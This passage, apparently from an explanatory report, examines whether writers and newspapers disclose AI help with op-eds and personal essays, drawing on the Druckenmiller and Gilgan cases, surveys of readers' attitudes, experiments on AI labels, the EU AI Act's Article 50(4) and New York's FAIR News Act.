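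The media critic Dan Kennedy reaches a similar conclusion in more detail in *AI commentaries are an abomination* (2026). He explains that the ghostwriter of an op-ed usually talks to the person whose name will appear on it, and that this person approves the final text, but he still calls the byline deceptive. He would require disclosure of both ghostwriters and AI when a chief executive signs an op-ed, partly because disclosure would weaken the argument in readers' eyes, as he thinks it should if the executive couldn't be bothered to write it.

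Tofel, whom Kennedy quotes, sees less need to disclose a ghostwriter or AI when a president or chief executive signs an op-ed, because readers "likely understand roughly how this works." But he thinks editors must know who or what did the writing and make sure the signatory stands behind every word.

The Journal seems to have fallen short of even Tofel's more lenient standard. Gigot wrote that he "suspect[ed]" Druckenmiller's staff had helped with his earlier op-eds, which suggests he had never asked. The use of AI became public because a reporter for another outlet asked.

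The comparison with ghostwriters shows that someone who accepts a senator's undisclosed speechwriter can't consistently object to Druckenmiller's op-ed merely because he didn't compose every sentence. But disclosing both, as Kennedy proposes, would be just as consistent as disclosing neither. The tech investor Jason Calacanis took a harder line on X, calling it "unforgivable" to publish an AI-generated piece without saying so in the first sentence.

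A ghostwriter also differs from a chatbot. A ghostwriter can ask the author what an unclear claim means and can refuse to write something false. A chatbot can ask questions too, but if it invents the answer, there is no ghostwriter to be embarrassed. Spiers argues that composing sentences is a large part of thinking, so a writer who hands over the sentences also hands over some of the reasoning. That is plausible, but it applies equally to an executive who leaves the sentences to a human assistant. Her remark that AI resembles "the world's worst editor" is a criticism of quality, and it would not apply to a model that wrote better.

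Michael Socolow, a media historian at the University of Maine, told Columbia Journalism Review that the Journal was devaluing its opinion section "by making it fungible", or interchangeable. This objection applies more to AI than to ghostwriters, who differ from one another and can work for only so many clients. Thousands of would-be contributors can use the same chatbot at once.

The low cost of chatbots is also the best argument for allowing them. Jung pointed out to Benton that newspapers already print op-eds that communications staff have written or heavily edited for executives and officials. She said it would be hard to justify forbidding ordinary contributors to polish their own writing with AI, though she would not let AI generate the draft or the argument. A newspaper that bans AI but says nothing about ghostwriters still allows help with prose for anyone who can afford to hire a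 person.

### Whether this excuses a personal essay

Gilgan's essay would easily pass Gigot's test, because the story is hers and nobody has better standing to tell it. She isn't a famous investor, but "Modern Love" doesn't choose contributors for their fame, and most of them aren't professional writers either.

She passes the test so easily because Gigot designed it for a different kind of article. A three-sentence summary of Druckenmiller's op-ed would give an investor most of what mattered, but a summary of a "Modern Love" essay leaves out most of what people read it for, which is how one person sees and describes something that happened to them. The column's editors can't be choosing essays based on how important the writers are.

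Gigot's rule for his staff is therefore a better guide to a personal essay than his rule for contributors. He wrote that half the fun of reading Journal columnist Holman Jenkins is his "idiosyncratic style". People also read personal essays partly for the writer's own style.

Tofel's reason for not requiring disclosure doesn't apply to the "Modern Love" essay either. Readers may guess that a senator has a speechwriter, but they have no reason to suppose that a private person writing about her family has a ghostwriter. Many celebrities publish ghostwritten memoirs, but people who buy those books often know or suspect it, whereas "Modern Love" presents its essays as its contributors' own writing.

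A ghostwriter might also be better for a personal essay than a chatbot. Gilgan's chatbots had only what she typed, whereas a good ghostwriter interviews the subject and asks what the room looked like or what the child said next.

Jung's point about fairness does apply here, since a chatbot offers some of the help that other contributors got from teachers. That is a good reason to let writers ask a chatbot for criticism, but a weaker reason to let them publish its sentences as their own, because writing teachers don't normally write their students' sentences.

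### Unequal consequences

An article in The Atlantic compared Druckenmiller with Mia Ballard, whose novel *Shy Girl* was withdrawn by its publisher, Hachette, in March 2026 after suspicions that AI had helped write it. Ballard told The New York Times that she had not used AI herself, but that an acquaintance she had hired to edit an earlier, self-published version had. Druckenmiller lost nothing after saying that he used AI for everything. In a September article in Fortune, Dhawan (2026) also discussed this kind of unequal treatment.

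Drezner compared Druckenmiller with Hausmann, a closer match. Both men were experts criticizing the Trump administration's economic policy in a financial newspaper, and their columns appeared within about two weeks of each other. Hausmann's column drew a note from his editors and scornful coverage, while Druckenmiller's editor publicly defended him. Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026) reported that many people in finance praised Druckenmiller for using AI. Sahm called it "the sickest burn of 2026" because he hadn't even spent his own time explaining why Bessent was wrong.

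| Writer | Account of how AI was used | What the publisher did |
|---|---|---|
| Kate Gilgan | As a "collaborative editor", with nothing pasted in | No note reported |
| Alex Preston | To edit a draft, which added another critic's phrases | Editors' note; stopped working with him |
| Mia Ballard | Not by her, but by someone she hired to edit | Withdrew the novel |
| Ricardo Hausmann | To condense a longer draft, according to the Financial Times | Added a note |
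| Stanley Druckenmiller | For everything he writes, though not for "the whole thing" | Defended him; no note |
| Santiago Schnell | To refine a few arguments and check grammar | Declined to comment |

The consequences don't match how much AI each writer described using. Wealth is only one possible reason. Hausmann broke a written rule, and the Journal's opinion section doesn't seem to have had one for outside writers. Preston had copied from another critic. A novelist sells her prose, so a publisher that doubts who wrote a novel has more at stake than a newspaper with one op-ed. Gilgan and Schnell aren't billionaires, and their newspapers took no public action against them either.

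Druckenmiller was criticized too, as Calacanis and Banikarim show. But he could withstand it in a way that Ballard couldn't, because he doesn't write for a living, so no editor's decision threatens his income. That difference would remain even if every publisher adopted the same rule.

Gigot's test adds another inequality because it depends on who the author is. Using standing to decide who may have AI write their sentences favors people who are already well known, even if standing is a sensible requirement for an argument about the bond market. Spiers similarly argued that powerful people can get a dull op-ed published because of who they are, while unknown writers have to compete on the quality of their writing. If she is right, unknown writers have the most reason to seek help with their prose, but Gigot's test gives them the least protection when they get it.

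### Policies and disputes since September

Gigot had conceded, in To Vima's paraphrase, that the episode might tempt people to submit careless AI-generated work, which he said his editors would try to catch. Other publications wrote rules that autumn. Tornoe's *AI-generated cartoons and columns expose why newsrooms need stronger standards and transparency*, in the trade magazine Editor & Publisher, called on publishers to say clearly how and where they use AI, after disputes that by then involved cartoons as well as columns. On 9 October, Mills and Russo's *The American Conservative’s AI Writing Policy* (2026) presented the magazine's new policy as a way to keep the trust it had built with readers over 25 years. A month later, the student editors of the Columbia Daily Spectator in New York published *Reintroducing our editing process in the age of AI* (2026), a new explanation of how they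 handle op-eds.

The dispute over the Times's opinion essay of 25 November shows how the rules on AI use now depend on the publication. The contributor, a psychotherapist who denies using AI, told Dupré that he was "fully aware" of the paper's ban and that its editors had revised the essay with him several times. He has also written recently for the Journal. If Pangram's finding were correct, he would have broken the Times's rules, but Gigot could have accepted the same use of AI, provided the opinions were the contributor's own.

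He asked Dupré whether writers must now spend time documenting how they work in case they have to defend themselves. The paper did not respond to Dupré's request for comment, and it is not publicly known whether its editors asked him for earlier drafts.

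## What readers want to be told, and the effects of disclosure

As far as anyone has reported, the Times put no notice about AI on Gilgan's essay, and the Journal put none on Druckenmiller's op-ed. Most people say they want to be able to tell when a text comes from AI. But a label can make readers trust an honest writer less, and probably neither the EU's law nor a bill awaiting signature in New York would require one on an essay like Gilgan's.

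### What Americans told Pew

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025, a few months before the essay ran. According to Search Engine Journal, 76 percent said it was extremely or very important to know whether pictures, videos or text came from AI or from people. Only 12 percent felt confident that they could tell the difference.

The same article said that 76 percent "want AI content labeled", which overstates their answers. Someone who wants to know where a text came from might prefer a good detector, or a newspaper that prints no AI text. Still, a label is the obvious remedy for people who doubt they can recognize AI text, and most are right to doubt it. In the experiment by Russell and colleagues, people who didn't use chatbots for writing did little better than chance.

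Pew Research Center also asked how people would react if they liked something and later learned that AI had been involved. The table shows four of the seven situations in *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*.

| What people liked at first | Would react negatively | No change |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate's speech that AI had helped to write | 71% | 25% |
| An informative news article that AI had written | 56% | 36% |
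| A painting made by AI | 49% | 48% |
| A song created by AI | 38% | 58% |

These questions match Gilgan's case in that her readers also found out afterwards. But they are a poor guide to how a label affects readers who see it before they start. The answers also reflect how people expect to feel, which may differ from how they would feel about a real article.

None of the situations in the table involves a personal essay. Readers might judge an essay by how much it moved them, as they would a song, or by whether the writer meant it, as they would a speech. The share reacting negatively could therefore be anywhere in the table's range, or outside it.

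The speech is the only one of the four in which AI merely "helped", yet it drew the worst reaction. This suggests that the word "assisted" may not reassure readers. But people were asked how they would feel about the candidate, while the other questions were about the work. Pew also didn't ask about a speech by a human speechwriter, so we can't tell how much of the 71 percent reflects feelings about AI and how much reflects feelings about politicians who don't write their own words.

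Unfamiliarity with AI doesn't easily explain the negative reactions. Among adults under 30, 66 percent would like the painting less and 53 percent the song, compared with 36 and 26 percent of those aged 65 and over. The share who would like the news article less ranged from 42 percent of Black adults to 62 percent of White adults. A newspaper that labels an article can therefore expect different groups of readers to respond differently.

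### Comfort with AI writing and AI editing

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford, asks how comfortable people are with news made in different ways. Its 2026 survey covered Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* that only 12 percent were comfortable with news made entirely by AI.

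The 2025 figure was also 12 percent, according to *What the public wants*, an article on the trade site journalism.co.uk. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the institute has earlier data for only six of the nine countries. But Felix Simon, one of the report's three researchers, writes that 38 percent of people had used generative AI to get information in the previous week, up from 24 percent a year earlier. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) also reports that 72 percent of those who used AI for news trusted the answers. This group is small and self-selected, but its answers suggest that some people accept AI-written news from a chatbot, even though many readers don't want it from a newspaper.

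In 2025, comfort rose with the amount of human involvement, up to 62 percent for news made entirely by people. More than a third of people didn't say they were comfortable even with news that involved no AI, so 62 percent, rather than 100, is the fair comparison for the 12 percent.

The 2025 survey also found that people preferred AI in behind-the-scenes jobs such as editing and translation. This is the best survey evidence that readers distinguish between AI-generated text and AI-assisted writing, and it supports Gilgan if the chatbots did only what she says. But "editing" is a broad term, and respondents who were thinking of software correcting a reporter's punctuation did not necessarily approve of an essayist asking several chatbots how to show emotion.

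Readers who are comfortable with a practice may also still want to be told about it. In a 2025 survey by Trusting News, an organization that studies trust in journalism, more than 60 percent of respondents said news organizations should use AI only if they had clear ethical guidelines for it. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative reports this finding in *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). A published policy might satisfy some of these people without a label on each article.

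Simon reports that 24 percent of people had seen an AI label in the previous week, although the newspaper audit found that disclosure is rare. Both can be true because someone who reads dozens of articles a week can come across a label even if most AI text has none. Readers can therefore infer very little from the absence of a label.

### What happened when researchers added labels

Prajod and Cools (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed news articles to 40 people. Each article carried no AI label, a one-line label or a detailed one. The researchers also varied the subject (politics or lifestyle) and the level of AI involvement (low or high), and each person saw only some of the 12 combinations. They measured trust with a standard questionnaire and recorded whether people checked the sources and whether they chose to subscribe.

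About two thirds of the participants said they preferred detailed labels. Most of those who preferred a one-line label wanted the option to see more detail. Prajod and Cools concluded that only some labels reduce trust, and that newspapers face a trade-off between readers' desire for transparency and their trust in AI-assisted news.

*Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) gives more specific results from an experiment with 34 participants, which may overlap with the experiment by Prajod and Cools. Participants who read news with detailed labels trusted it less than those who saw a one-line label. The one-line label did not reduce trust compared with no label.

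However, one-line labels could also lead readers to search the text for signs of AI, because readers knew that it had played a part but not what part. This would harm a personal essay more than a weather report, since a reader who is checking each phrase for chatbot-like writing pays little attention to the story.

Both experiments are small. If two thirds of 40 people prefer detailed labels, the share among similar readers could be anywhere from about half to four fifths. Even if all 34 people in the other experiment had seen every kind of label, it would have had a good chance of detecting a drop in trust only if the drop was about half a standard deviation or more. A one-line label could easily cause a smaller drop that the experiment missed. Both experiments used news, so they don't show how readers would react to a label on a memoir or a short story. Their closest measure of whether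 people still want to read the work was whether they chose to subscribe, and trust is not the same as perceived quality.

### Whether "AI checked the grammar" would help

On the available evidence, detailed labels do more damage than vague ones. But the detailed labels in the experiment described human oversight, editorial accountability and how to report an error. They may have alarmed readers simply by being long, or by bringing up errors readers hadn't thought about. A short statement that AI did something minor, such as "the author used a chatbot to check the grammar", is different. It might do less damage than "This essay was written with AI" because it rules out the worst interpretation, which the vaguer label invites.

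*Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* also reports that readers valued some individual details, such as knowing that a person was involved. A short label that names the human's role as well as the AI's might therefore do better than either version in the experiment. Gilgan's could have read "The author wrote this essay and asked AI chatbots for feedback", with a link to a fuller account. Nobody appears to have tested such a label on an essay.

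The label would also have to be true. If Gilgan kept sentences that a chatbot had rephrased, calling the AI's help "feedback" would be misleading, and the Times couldn't have checked it without her drafts. A label that makes AI's role sound small would also attract writers who had used it for more, and readers would eventually learn to discount the label.

Judging labels by how much they reduce trust has a more basic problem, which is that lower trust is harmful only if the text deserved more. In the newspaper audit, articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated contained hallucinations far more often than those it had labeled human-written. Readers should be warier of the first kind, so a label that makes them warier is working. But readers who trust an accurate, carefully revised essay less because its author asked a chatbot about the opening are making a mistake, at least if accuracy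 is what they care about. The experiments measured how much people trusted the articles, but it would be more useful to measure whether labels lead people to trust accurate articles more than inaccurate ones.

Readers can also trust an outlet too much. The same paper warns that if detailed notices become routine, readers may scroll past them and assume that any outlet with a notice is open about its methods. The notice would then work like a "dark pattern", a design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make.

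### Why a writer might say nothing

A writer who tells readers about AI pays any cost in trust at once and for certain. A writer who says nothing pays only if somebody finds out. Silence is the cheaper choice on average whenever

chance of discovery × cost of discovery < cost of disclosing

If being discovered harms a writer three times as much as disclosing, for instance, the writer is better off staying silent as long as the chance of discovery is below one in three. We don't know how large either harm is for personal essays. But for most contributors the chance of discovery is probably well below one in three, because detectors miss some AI text and few readers run an essay through one.

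The chance of discovery also depends on how the writer used AI. Advice about a story arc leaves nothing in the wording for a detector to find, but whole paragraphs from a chatbot are often detectable. The writers who relied on AI least are therefore the safest if they stay silent, and they gain the least from disclosure. If they disclose anyway, they get a label that puts them in the same category as people who published a chatbot's draft, while someone who relied on AI more and stays silent gets no label. Gilgan's candor put her at this kind of disadvantage. If she had refused to answer The Atlantic, the magazine would have had only conflicting detector results.

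A newspaper has more reason to disclose AI assistance than any single contributor does, because it publishes so much. If it prints 100 undisclosed AI-assisted pieces and each has a 1 percent chance of discovery, the chance that readers catch at least one is about 63 percent. If they do, the embarrassment spreads to the other 99 and to everything else in the paper. But the newspaper depends on contributors to tell it how they used AI.

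A newspaper could avoid this by printing a line on every guest piece about how it was written, including pieces written without AI. Honest writers would no longer stand out for disclosing AI use, and dishonest ones would have to lie rather than just say nothing. The Washington Post already asks its guest writers for a declaration, but to its editors rather than its readers. A line on every essay would be dull, and it would work only if the newspaper were also willing to publish writers who admitted to some AI use. Under the Times's current rules for freelancers, an essay usually wouldn't run if its writer admitted to using AI.

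### The European Union's rule on AI text

The EU's AI Act has one provision aimed at published text, Article 50(4). According to compliancehub.wiki, a site about regulation, it requires "deployers", the people and organizations that use AI systems, to disclose when text they publish on matters of public interest is AI-generated or AI-manipulated. The duty doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text and holds editorial responsibility for it.

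The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the EU had amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed several other deadlines but not this one, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that companies whose AI systems were already on the market have longer to comply with Article 50(2), which requires AI providers to mark their systems' output in a form that software can read.

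Article 50(4) does not cover Gilgan's essay, because the essay was published before the rule's start date. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, notes that such content does not need a label added afterwards. If the same essay appeared today and the Act applied to an American newspaper with European readers, a court would first have to decide whether a mother's account of losing custody is a matter of public interest. The text might count as AI-generated or AI-manipulated if the chatbots rephrased parts of it, but not if Gilgan only took their advice. Even then, it would not need a label if a Times editor had reviewed it and the paper had taken responsibility for it, because the exception would apply.

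Druckenmiller's op-ed is a better test because it was plainly about a matter of public interest and came out three weeks after the duty began. The exception would probably cover it too, if the Journal's editors had properly reviewed it. The Financial Times put a note on Hausmann's column, which is more than this rule would seem to require.

Editors can't assume that a quick glance counts as review. Another law firm analysis, Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*, points out that the European Commission's guidelines describe the exclusions in Article 50 in much more detail than the Act does. An exclusion that seems to apply may turn out to be narrower than it looks in the Act.

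The exception makes sense if the danger is false information that nobody takes responsibility for, although human review doesn't catch everything, as the invented Poilievre quotation showed. It doesn't help readers who want to know whether the credited author wrote an essay's sentences, because an editor can take full responsibility for a text without knowing that.

### New York's bill

New York's Senate passed a bill on AI in news on 4 June 2026, with 53 votes in favor, and the Assembly passed it on 5 June, according to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation. Patricia Fahy, the bill's Senate sponsor, said in The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act Heads to Hochul for Signature* (2026) that she wanted to protect public trust in reporting. Earlier versions also covered job security, human oversight and the privacy of sources, but the legislature kept only the labeling requirement.

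The New York State Senate bill *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would require a conspicuous notice at the top of the page for news media content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI. "News media" is broad enough to include newspapers, magazines, newsletters and websites. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation and to impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offense and $5,000 for each later one.

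A single sentence exempts content eligible for copyright registration from the notice requirement. In the United States, copyright requires a human author, but a work with parts generated by AI can qualify if a person wrote or creatively arranged enough of it. Most articles that a person has seriously worked on would therefore be exempt. The requirement would mainly affect text that a newspaper published more or less as the AI produced it.

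Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to sign or veto the bill, and nobody appears to have reported either by early December. If she signed on the last day, it would take effect on 1 March 2027. On 20 November she vetoed a different bill, which would have required AI platforms to warn users that AI answers might be inaccurate. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that she thought it too inflexible and was concerned that it covered artistic and expressive content, which could conflict with free-speech protections. Requiring newspapers to print a notice raises the free-speech concern at least as strongly. However, she has signed a law that requires advertisers to label AI-generated performers.

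Unions support the news bill. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that newsrooms can change their AI guidelines at will and that nobody can enforce them. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press replied that advertising has less constitutional protection than editorial content, and that the bill would make newspapers carry a message the government had chosen. He also worried about letting courts halt publication.

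Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, objected that "substantial" is too vague for a newsroom to apply. The Times's principles have had the same problem since 2024, but the state doesn't penalize a newspaper for misjudging its own policy.

Guest essays would create a further difficulty because the bill makes no exception for a newspaper that doesn't know what its contributor did. An editor whom a writer had deceived could still be in breach. The bill would also let the attorney general issue subpoenas, which might reach drafts and chat logs. Those records could settle a dispute like the one over Gilgan's essay, but many journalists would rather leave such a dispute unresolved than have a state official demand the records.

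### A draft that both a chatbot and an editor have changed

The table shows how both laws would apply to essays that a newspaper's editor has reviewed and edited before publication, assuming that the EU rule covers the newspaper, the subject is of public interest and Hochul signs the bill.

| What the contributor did first | Label under Article 50(4)? | Label under New York's bill? |
|---|---|---|
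| Took a chatbot's advice but wrote every sentence | No | No |
| Kept some sentences that a chatbot had rephrased | No, because of the editor's review | Probably not |
| Revised a draft that a chatbot had mostly written | No, because of the editor's review | In doubt: AI may have "substantially composed" it, but the revisions may make it eligible for copyright |
| Submitted a chatbot's text unchanged | No, if the review was thorough enough | Probably, unless the editor's changes were extensive |

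Gilgan's own account puts her in the first or second row, where neither law would require a label. Even if the chatbots did far more than she says, it is doubtful that New York's law would require one, and the EU's probably would not.

New York's bill might still apply to an essay from 2025. It covers content "accessible within the state" and, unlike the EU's rule as FEDIL describes it, doesn't exempt what is already online. If the bill becomes law, newspapers may have to decide whether to search their archives for AI text that nobody told them about.
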